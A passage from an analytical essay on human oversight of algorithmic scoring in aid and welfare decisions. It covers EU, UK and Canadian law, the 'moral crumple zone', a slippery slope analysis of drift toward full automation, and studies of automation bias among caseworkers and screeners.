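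The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. They also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally wouldn't know enough to explain it.

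Similar arrangements are common in aid. Suppose a ministry scores households and sends the scores to municipalities, which formally award the grants. If municipal staff refuse nearly every household below the cutoff, the ministry's scoring would probably count as the decision, and the ministry would have to explain the logic to families who asked. How far the ruling applies is less certain when one agency both calculates the score and awards the grant, because that agency already has the information and the gap that worried the judges is smaller.

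The court also gave no percentage at which relying on a score becomes drawing strongly on it. The Austrian data protection authority didn't have to settle this in a September 2025 decision, because the facts were clear. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, based on a credit agency's score. The authority found no human involvement in the rejection. The case would be much harder if an official read each file and almost always agreed with the score, since a low override rate alone doesn't show deference.

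Even where Article 22 applies, an organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Consent is a poor basis for aid decisions. Vinck and Pham point out that people in crises often hand over information because they cannot register or get services otherwise. A welfare ministry would more naturally rely on a law. The Court of Justice held that the safeguards in such a law must include at least the right to get human intervention, give one's own view and challenge the decision. Because people can use these rights after the decision, a parliament could lawfully approve a system that stops payments first and provides a human reviewer later, if the person asks for one.

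The EU is now revising Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have moved away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), written on behalf of Austrian workers, objected to this, as did EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. The member states' compromise kept the ban and its limited exceptions, according to an April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Their June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), clarified that an organisation could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This matters more to banks than to aid applicants, who rarely have a contract for their benefits.

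None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

### The AI Act, Britain and Canada

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even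 when other evidence shows it is wrong. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every benefit decision. An official who monitors automatic decisions and can intervene might be enough, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to each decision. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not cover Catalonia's system for unpaid energy bills.

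The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. That reason is sensible, but the delay means agencies can install benefit systems for another sixteen months without meeting the Act's rules on oversight.

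Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matter in many disability claims. The change may matter less for benefits than for private companies, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation.

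Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this has to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful, which could set a demanding standard or accept a quick glance at a screen. As in the EU, a claimant may reach a human only by asking for one after losing the money. People who are ill, or who don't understand the letter, are the least likely to ask.

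Canada links human involvement to the possible harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so an agency can't avoid it by calling a tool advisory. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels:

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human involvement |
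|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High; hard to reverse and lasting | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | A person makes the final decision |

A week's delay to a small grant might fall under level II, while withdrawing long-term care would probably fall under level III or IV. Departments must also train staff to review, explain and oversee the system. Using different levels seems better than applying one rule to every decision, but each department assesses its own system and has an incentive to choose a low level. The Directive is also more precise about who makes the final decision than about how carefully that person must review the case. It binds only federal bodies, while the provinces run most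 of Canada's social assistance.

### Agencies outside national law

Many of the largest aid agencies can ignore most of these laws. UN agencies are immune from national courts under a 1946 convention and follow their own data protection rules. UNHCR, for example, adopted a general policy on personal data in 2022. NGOs usually have no such immunity, and one established in the EU has to follow the GDPR even when it handles data in a camp on another continent.

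This can reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling was meant to close. Suppose UNHCR scores refugee families and a European NGO pays cash to those above a cutoff. If the NGO draws strongly on the score, the ruling suggests that the scoring is the decision, so the duty to explain it would fall on UNHCR. But a family can't take UNHCR to a European court. The family can question the NGO, which may not know how the score works.

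Internal policies therefore matter more here. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also has legal immunities in many countries, has adopted an AI policy. Vinck and Pham summarise its requirements as precaution, doing no harm, transparency, explainability, responsibility and accountability. Explainability is probably the most useful of these for a reviewer, because it's hard to disagree sensibly with a score without knowing what went into it. But an applicant who thinks the ICRC has broken its own policy will generally have to complain to the ICRC. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy reports that 75 percent of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI at work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy on it.

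### The moral crumple zone

A person kept in the loop can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

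One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because an indicator in the control room showed the command to close the valve, not its actual position. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because of misleading information in the control room, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Elish argues that "human error" became the main explanation in both cases even though designers and managers had created much of the situation, but doesn't claim that the operators were blameless.

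The same thing could happen in aid. McElhinney and colleagues list "responsibility without control" among the problems of humanitarian AI, and they note that agencies buy systems whose workings they can't fully see. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy recommends naming a person who is accountable for the outcome of every decision that AI informs. This is good advice only if that person can find out why a family scored badly and do something about it, because otherwise the agency has just chosen someone to blame in advance.

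The comparison is imperfect because a plane crash leads to an inquiry, whereas a family that wrongly loses its food ration may never come to anyone's attention, and then nobody takes the blame. Fear of blame can still affect decisions. If an agency questions staff about every override but never about approvals, approving is the safest choice for a caseworker. The same guide warns that people won't override a recommendation if doing so feels risky or bureaucratic. An agency could reduce the problem by recording approvals and overrides and reviewing a sample of each, so that a careless approval carries as much risk for the caseworker as a careless override.

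### When review is genuine

Vinck and Pham argue that organisations should define what human review involves instead of offering it as a general assurance. They say reviewers need the authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's technical and contextual limitations, and access to records of its inputs and outputs. They also call for an appeal process that people can use in practice.

Samira, an invented caseworker, works for an NGO in a refugee settlement. Software scores the families who receive cash and recommends removing those above a poverty line from the program. Today it recommends removing a widow with four children. Her record still lists her adult son as a wage earner in the household, but he left for the city in spring and sends no money home.

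Samira has the authority to keep any family on the list for three months without asking her manager. A family can also appeal at a desk near the settlement's food store, explain its case in its own language and get an answer from a different officer within a week.

Her understanding is incomplete. She knows the settlement well, and knows that a charity donated the metal roofs, so a good roof doesn't mean a family has money. But nobody has told her whether the formula counts roofs, or that it is unreliable for families who have recently lost an earner. She also fails the condition on records, because her screen shows only the family's name and final score, so she can't see that the son is still listed.

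Samira will probably override the result if the widow comes to the office and describes how little the family eats, but she has no reason to if she sees only the file. The widow can appeal, but she doesn't know about the outdated entry either, so she may spend the hearing arguing that she is poor when correcting the record would be the quickest remedy. If nobody spots the mistake, the removal will carry Samira's name, which puts her in a moral crumple zone.

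Vinck and Pham say agencies should not use AI to determine access to assistance without a meaningful appeal and a person with clear authority to reverse the result. Samira's NGO arguably meets that minimum while failing two of the four conditions for genuine review. Those failures would be easy to fix if the software uses a proxy means test, which is mostly addition. The screen could list each trait and how much it added to the family's predicted spending, and Samira would see the son on the list at once. With a complex machine-learning model, such a list is harder to produce and may be misleading.

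Their conditions come from a short commentary that doesn't test whether reviewers who meet them catch more errors. The conditions also don't include having enough time. If the NGO gave Samira the missing records and training but doubled her caseload, she would meet all four conditions but wouldn't have time to phone a family and check who still lives there.

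## The slippery slope argument, premise by premise

Samira's NGO could repair its review with a better screen, some training and a smaller caseload. A critic might still tell the NGO not to buy the software. The critic expects that managers will let the review decay whatever they promise now, and that in ten years nobody in Samira's office will have the power to keep a family on the list. This is a slippery slope argument, which opposes a first step because it makes a worse later step likely.

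### When the argument is a fallacy

Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, sets out the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's influential 1985 account. Someone who makes a slippery slope argument accepts that the decision at hand, the "instant case", is unobjectionable, but holds that it makes a later, objectionable decision, the "danger case", more likely. For Samira's NGO, buying the software is the instant case and ending her power to override it is the danger case. A critic who thinks the software gives bad advice has a simpler argument against buying it and doesn't need a slippery slope. Mayo adds that there must be steps between the two cases. Without them, the change is what Mayo calls a "cliff", as it would be if an agency bought the software one day and dismissed its caseworkers the next.

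Scholars still disagree about exactly how to define a slippery slope argument, as Stancu (2026) reports in *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between*, but many separate a logical form of the argument from a causal one.

In the logical form, the critic says that there is no principled line between the first step and the last, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. The argument can be applied to automation because automation comes in degrees, which *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook, describes as a spectrum rather than a binary. By this reasoning, if 30 minutes is enough time to review a family's file, then so is 29, so is 28, and eventually so is no time at all. The puzzle of the heap has the same form: removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain must count as one. *Slippery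 Slope Arguments*, a survey article for the journal Philosophy Compass, reports wide agreement that such reasoning is invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that is no reason to have no limit. An agency could likewise require 15 minutes per file without proving that 14 is too few. There is also a fairly sharp line at full automation, which begins when nobody can change the result before it takes effect.

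The causal form of the slippery slope argument is a prediction about later decisions. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, an article on law and politics, defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. This can happen even if there is a clear line between the two decisions, because the people in charge later may not draw the line there. The later decision doesn't have to be inevitable. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) claims only that each step makes the next more likely.

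Whether a causal slippery slope argument is a fallacy depends on how strongly someone states it and what support they offer. Walton's book-length study (1992) holds that the argument can reasonably shift the burden of proof to the other side. According to van der Burg's review, the book concludes that the argument is a fallacy only when someone pushes it too hard or words it too strongly. The claim "If software ranks families, machines will inevitably decide who eats" would be a fallacy by that standard. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) suggests that a poor slope argument is fallacious because it claims that one thing follows from another without any evidence of how or why.

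Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, adds two conditions that distinguish a slippery slope from an ordinary warning about consequences, such as the side effects listed on a medicine bottle. There must be a grey zone where nobody can say exactly where the line is, and whoever enters it must lose the ability to stop. In an aid office, the grey zone lies between genuine review and review in name only. An agency that does not record how carefully its staff check files can pass through this zone without noticing.

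### The five premises

Applied to aid decisions, the causal argument has five premises:

1. Tools enter as advice to a person who decides.
2. Review then tends to become acceptance.
3. Review that changes little looks like waste, so authorities remove it.
4. Nothing reliably stops this before the person has no power.
5. The result is worse for applicants than keeping real human decisions.

Volokh describes several mechanisms by which one decision leads to another. He draws them from legislatures and courts and did not look closely at administrative decisions, but most have a counterpart in an aid office. The aid examples below are invented unless they come from earlier sections.

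#### Tools enter as advice

Many systems have made decisions from the start rather than advising officials. British law has let computers make benefit decisions since 1998, and when a fixed rule calculates a payment from a claimant's income, an official may have nothing to approve. The slippery slope argument does not apply to such a system, so a critic has to object to the system itself. The starting point also depends on what the tool replaced. If Kenyan clerks could not depart from the old 17-question poverty test, they lost no discretion when a statistical formula replaced it.

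A researcher could find out how often tools start as advisory by taking a broad list of them and checking what staff were allowed to do with each tool's output at launch. Staff manuals and regulations would be better evidence than press releases, because an agency has an incentive to call its tool advisory regardless of what staff are allowed to do with its output.

#### Review becomes acceptance

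In Volokh's attitude-altering mechanism, people lack the time to judge every policy themselves, so they treat a policy's existence as some evidence that it is sound. Volokh expects this more often where a subject looks complex and people have no strong views on it. A poverty formula fits that description well. Suppose a new caseworker joins an office that has used a score for three years. She meets a family that seems poorer than its score, but she assumes that headquarters must have tested the formula and approves the refusal, without ever having considered whether software should make the decision.

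Tolerance of small changes works differently because it doesn't require persuading anyone. An office that cut its reviews from 30 minutes to five at once would meet strong opposition. If it cut five minutes a year instead, each cut might seem too small to oppose. Volokh observes that people save their limited attention for big changes, and that reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series than the first.

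The standard of comparison can also shift. *Slippery Slope Arguments* retells an example about the forger Han van Meegeren, which Bernard Williams took from Nelson Goodman. Experts accepted van Meegeren's increasingly poor forged Vermeers because they compared each one with a group of paintings that already included earlier fakes. A manager who compares this year's reviews only with last year's can make the same mistake.

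A study by Adam Corner and colleagues, described in the survey, provides a little experimental support for this. Participants used the number of animal species in an area to judge whether it deserved special status for its natural beauty. A significant number of those who had said no changed their minds when they learned that a similar area had received the status. Counting species is much simpler than judging a family's needs, and the survey is cautious about extending the result to moral decisions.

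The obvious objection is that staff may agree with a tool because it's right. They may also become more sceptical over time, as they learn which families it misjudges. A researcher could test this by slipping files with known errors into the caseload at launch and again three years later, then checking whether staff catch fewer of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, cites evidence that overseeing a usually reliable system makes even experts complacent, and that training doesn't easily prevent it. The next section covers research on human reviewers, which addresses whether this also holds for benefits decisions.

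#### Authorities remove review that changes little

Volokh's best-known mechanism is about cost. In a hypothetical city, a proposal for street cameras needs about 55 percent of the vote to pass. Cameras with face recognition would get only 42 percent. Another 14 percent of voters want only plain cameras, so plain cameras pass with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for them, another 18 percent, who had objected only to the price, think it might as well get full use out of them. Face recognition then passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least, although nobody's opinions have changed.

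Managers at an aid agency can have the same mixture of preferences as voters in a referendum. Suppose an NGO's finance director would rather pay for caseworkers than for software, but thinks paying for both is the worst option. While the NGO has no software, she opposes full automation. Then a donor pays to clean up the registration records, build a scoring model and connect it to the payment system. The director now supports full automation, because it requires little more than a change of settings and would save the caseworkers' salaries.

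Review is also expensive to run properly. Volokh points out that a compromise can be unstable simply because it is hard to administer, and an advisory tool with genuine review is that kind of compromise. Managers may also misjudge the value of review, because the benefits of software, such as faster payments, are easy to count, while its harms can fall on families who never find out that they qualified. If payments speed up after an agency adopts the software, a manager may blame caseworkers for the remaining delay, even if they spend that time catching mistakes.

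Some people in industry already expect to remove reviewers. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one participant strongly supported keeping a human in the loop in the energy industry but expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Several others predicted a similar move from approving actions to supervising them. They described this as progress, but they were talking about plans, not changes that had already happened. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that organisations will remove human approval as a bottleneck where software can repair a security flaw in seconds. The pressure to save time is probably weaker in aid, because a few minutes' checking rarely matters to a family that has waited weeks.

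This premise is questionable because an agency has legal and reputational reasons to keep a reviewer who never changes a decision, and may do so for decades. The slide would then stop at de facto automation, which may be bad enough but falls short of the argument's conclusion.

An authority might also take away overrides for the opposite reason, because staff were using them often and inconsistently. The order of events and the reasons officials gave at the time can help distinguish the two explanations. If budget papers cite a low override rate as grounds for ending review, that supports the premise. If officials complained about too many overrides, caseworkers lost the power because they used it, not because they accepted the system's recommendations.

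#### Nothing reliably stops the process

One decision can change who has influence over the next. Volokh's example is a new government programme, which creates employees and beneficiaries with an interest in its growth. In aid, power could shift towards the supplier. Suppose a ministry stops hiring caseworkers after it buys a scoring system. Eight years later, their union has half as many members, the supplier has a national contract to protect, and few people remember how to assess a family without the score. A proposal to end overrides of the score would then meet much less resistance than at the start.

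A common reply is that a society able to refuse the first step will be able to refuse the later ones. Volokh answers that people may still be able to stop but no longer want to. Different people may also make the later decisions. The director who promised Samira's colleagues that they would always have the last word may be replaced in three years by someone who made no such promise.

Laws can protect human control more firmly than promises do. The interview study includes a defence-surveillance case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the organisation cannot relax human control however good the technology becomes. Courts, elections and public anger have also stopped many government projects. To assess the premise, a researcher would collect attempts to take power away from human decision-makers, including failed ones, and record what opposed each attempt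 and how many people lost aid before the opposition succeeded. A single success wouldn't refute the premise, which is only that nothing *reliably* stops the slide. If a court takes four years to restore human review, many families will already have lost aid.

#### The result is worse for applicants

Caseworkers can be slow, prejudiced or wrong, and an agency may not be able to afford enough of them. A fair comparison sets automated decisions against the human decisions the agency would actually make on its budget. The philosopher Thomas Douglas has a more general objection to slippery slope arguments. He argues that if people in the future come to accept a practice, that is a reason to think it may be acceptable, so the more likely a slide is, the less likely its end is to be bad. *Slippery Slope Arguments* replies that this objection fails when the fear is that people with different values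 will get their way. That reply seems right for aid, where managers and donors could be content with a system that the families it excludes would never have agreed to.

Testing this premise requires comparing outcomes for similar applicants under both arrangements, such as how many were wrongly refused, how long they waited and how many won their appeals. The comparison would have to include people who gave up without appealing, because appeal records omit them.

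This premise also fits awkwardly with the claim that review becomes acceptance. If caseworkers already accept almost every recommendation, families lose little more when the agency formally removes the caseworkers. The families lose the rare override and perhaps the chance that a new manager will revive the review, but most of the harm came earlier. In the essay *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Hugh LaFollette argues that even when a causal slope argument is cogent, another argument usually makes the same point better. Here, critics could object to nominal review directly, without predicting what the agency will do next.

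### Do critics select the disasters?

A sceptic may accept that all this can happen but doubt that it happens often, because critics cite the cases that went wrong. Suppose 200 agencies adopt advisory tools and ten of them end up with full automation. Journalists cover eight of those ten and two of the other 190. Someone who reads all the coverage will see full automation in eight of ten cases, although the true rate is 5 percent.

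Selection can also hide slippage. Formal automation shows up in an agency's rules, so the published cases may overrepresent it and miss much de facto automation. The best remedy is to list tools when agencies adopt them and follow every one. Volokh also suggests studying cases where a slope looked plausible but no slippage occurred. The British welfare department's decision to stop routinely holding payments on flagged claims might be one such case.

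Even a complete list would not show whether the first decision caused the later one. Volokh concedes that it is often hard to tell whether the later decision would have happened anyway. A government that is short of money might automate its benefits even if its caseworkers had never used an advisory tool. To find out whether the tool made a difference, a researcher would need to compare that government with similar ones that never adopted such a tool. Case studies can show how a slide happens and what might have prevented it, but not how likely it is.

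### How likely is the whole slide?

Suppose an agency is considering a trial of scoring software, and its advisers estimate the following probabilities. The figures are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The trial leads to routine use as advice | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Review becomes acceptance | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Managers move to end the review | 0.5 | 0.32 |
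| Nothing stops them | 0.6 | 0.19 |

The probability that the agency reaches full automation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.19, even though no single step is unlikely. A critic who concludes that full automation is probable because each step is plausible has failed to multiply the probabilities.

The multiplication works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.5 is the chance that managers end review *in an office where staff accept nearly everything*. In an office where staff still catch errors, the chance might be only 0.1. Since 70 percent of offices that adopt the tool are of the first kind and 30 percent are of the second, the average across all of them is 0.38. Using that average in the table would give a total of 0.14, which is too low because the steps tend to occur together. The table also covers only one route to full automation. Managers sometimes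 end reviews that were working well, and including those cases would raise the overall chance slightly.

A probability of 0.19 can still justify precaution if the outcome is bad enough. If full automation would wrongly leave out 400 more families a year than the present system, the expected loss is 0.19 × 400, or about 76 families a year. If the advisory tool is expected to help the agency reach 50 families it now misses, the trial would do more harm than good on average, even though it will probably turn out well.

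That calculation assumes the agency would never automate without the trial. If there is a 10 percent chance that it would do so anyway, perhaps because a donor insists, the trial adds only 0.09 to the risk, or about 36 families, and is then worth running. Refusing the trial could also be risky, because an agency that falls behind on its caseload might later buy a fully automated system in a hurry.

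The agency may also do better to accept the tool with a binding limit on its use than to accept or refuse it as it stands. Volokh argues that a firm right against the feared outcome can make people more willing to accept a modest first step, because they have less reason to fear the next one. Suppose the agency adopts a binding rule that only a person may stop a family's aid, and this lowers the last figure in the table from 0.6 to 0.2. The overall probability then falls to about 0.06 and the expected loss to about 25 families, so the agency could run the trial even if it would never have automated without it.

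## What human reviewers do with algorithmic advice

The second premise of the slippery slope argument is that people who review a tool's advice tend to end up just accepting it. Researchers have studied this in job centres, on a child-protection hotline and in experiments on hiring and lending. They often find automation bias, in which people rely too much on a tool's advice. But they also find algorithm aversion, in which people reject the advice after seeing the tool make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Both lead to bad decisions, but only automation bias supports the premise.

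Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a caseworker overlooks a hungry family because the software did not flag it. In an error of commission, a caseworker stops a family's aid on the software's recommendation, despite evidence in the file that the family qualifies.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

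Green first finds that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges tend to make the opposite mistake, frequently overriding a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

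The police behaved as the slippery slope argument assumes, but the judges kept overruling the tool, often badly. Caseworkers who behaved like the judges would not drift into de facto automation, though their agency might decide it would do better without them.

The second finding is that requiring human oversight lends legitimacy to faulty tools. When critics attack an algorithm, officials can reply that a person makes the decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing on the understanding that they would use their discretion. If reviewers miss the tool's mistakes, the agency and the supplier can blame them, a problem known as the "moral crumple zone".

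Green shows that officials use oversight to justify their tools. It is harder to show that they would have rejected the tools without it, and a government under pressure to cut costs might well have adopted them anyway. Much of the evidence for the first finding comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, where the work differs from assessing a family's needs. Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it, and acknowledges that some field evidence is more encouraging.

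### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information, eight from the person's registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk picked answers from fixed lists. People in the second profile got most of the resources. The third profile, which covered about 30 percent of the unemployed, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them very little.

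Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, cites early statistics showing that they overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases. Later research put the figure below 4 percent. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. They had to give a reason for changing a profile but not for accepting one.

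The accuracy of the software probably doesn't explain such low figures. Ministry documents show that officials had tuned the formula to put fixed proportions of people in each profile, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

The Polish clerks went along with a tool that many of them thought was bad, whereas in the process Volokh describes, people come to believe that a policy is sound because it exists. The clerks were already accepting almost everything when the early statistics came out, so there is little sign of a gradual slide. An agency with similar working conditions might therefore have de facto automation from the first month.

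However, the override rate misses some of the clerks' influence. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm seldom overrode it. They found that some clerks worked around it without openly correcting it, for instance through the interview answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Suppose a man has a bad back and few qualifications, and the clerk wants him to be eligible for training. She might record the lack of qualifications as his main obstacle if she thinks this will put him in the second profile. If it does, the statistics count her as having accepted the software's result.

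These workarounds may have helped some people, but only those who found a sympathetic clerk, and managers could not easily check whether clerks used them fairly. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied widely between offices. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling scheme was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. Clerks kept the final say throughout, so the Polish case supports the premise that reviewers accept what the software recommends, but not the premise that authorities then remove the review.

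### Allegheny County's call screeners

Screeners on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, were much more willing to disagree with their software. Since August 2016, a tool has scored most reports from 1 to 20 using government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the report is labeled "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

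After the launch, the county discovered that some families had been getting the wrong score because some database queries had returned zeros instead of real figures, such as counts of past events. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

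The tool clearly influenced the screeners. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but they chose them differently. They investigated 71 percent of the reports that the corrected scores would have labelled mandatory, up from 58 percent before the launch. The change came in the month of the launch and persisted.

But the reviewers did not always follow the scores. They investigated 66 percent of the reports labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those labelled that way only because of the fault. They did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, against about 30 percent of the others.

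The corrected score is only a prediction, so the screeners' agreement with it doesn't prove that they were right. The decisions social workers made after visiting the families are a better check, although these are also judgements. In the same range of scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated, but for only 15 percent of the other investigated families.

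De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch a tool's mistakes, which seems right, though the results for false alarms are weaker. The screeners investigated more than half of the families who had wrongly received the mandatory label. Below the highest scores, their ability to spot families whose risk the tool had overestimated was less clear. Screeners may reasonably prefer making an unnecessary visit to leaving a child in danger. In a benefits office, the same caution about fraud flags could mean stopping payments to people who had done nothing wrong.

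De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the details of the call, and they had the access and time to look up the county's records, where the correct history still appeared. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the study leaves open whether people hired later would do as well. Samira, the invented caseworker whose screen shows only a name and a score, has less information.

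### Experiments on deference

Researchers can study a fault like Allegheny's only when one happens to occur, but in an experiment they can choose the bad advice and compare people who receive it with people who don't.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a large experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people did timed sums and played a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

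Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Some had advice from a fair model, some had advice from a generic one, and some had none. Those with advice knew which model it came from, and the researchers had warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

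Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion and no automation bias among human reviewers, who mostly ignored the models' advice. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow a fair model than a discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

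The discriminatory advice still had an effect. Professionals without a model favoured women, those with a fair model favoured neither sex, and those with a generic model favoured men. A small influence can matter when it always favours the same group. Suppose officials choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and a tool that always recommends the man raises his chances from 50 to 55 percent. Fifty women then lose a place they would otherwise have had, even though the officials reject the advice 450 times. An agency would be wrong to treat those 450 overrides as proof of independent review. In the Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

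Research on recruitment has also found much stronger deference. Norton (2026) reports research in which recruiters followed biased AI hiring recommendations 90% of the time. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, four times over, first without advice and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, which may have made the advice easier to follow, because participants lost nothing by accepting it. Caseworkers may often face similarly close choices, since many families live near the poverty line and their files can look much alike.

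People may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied on AI more when it supported what they already believed, including one on public-sector decisions by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023). That study compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert in three experiments in the Netherlands, and did not find that people deferred more to the algorithm. In one experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. The researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the test with civil servants, so the study provides less evidence about officials than the citation might suggest.

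If selective deference occurs in aid offices, it would be hard to notice. A caseworker who distrusts single men might accept every recommendation to refuse them and question every recommendation to help them, and her overall override rate could still look normal.

In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine by the researchers who ran it, participants kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A caseworker who spends years in the job and meets the families again may learn more about which advice to ignore. But many caseworkers never find out what happened to a family they refused, so they may get little useful feedback.

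Training might reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and AI, though people who enter a military academy also differ from the public in other ways. It adds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A course that only warns caseworkers about trusting computers too much could therefore lead them to reject good advice.

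### Why reviewers accept what they are given

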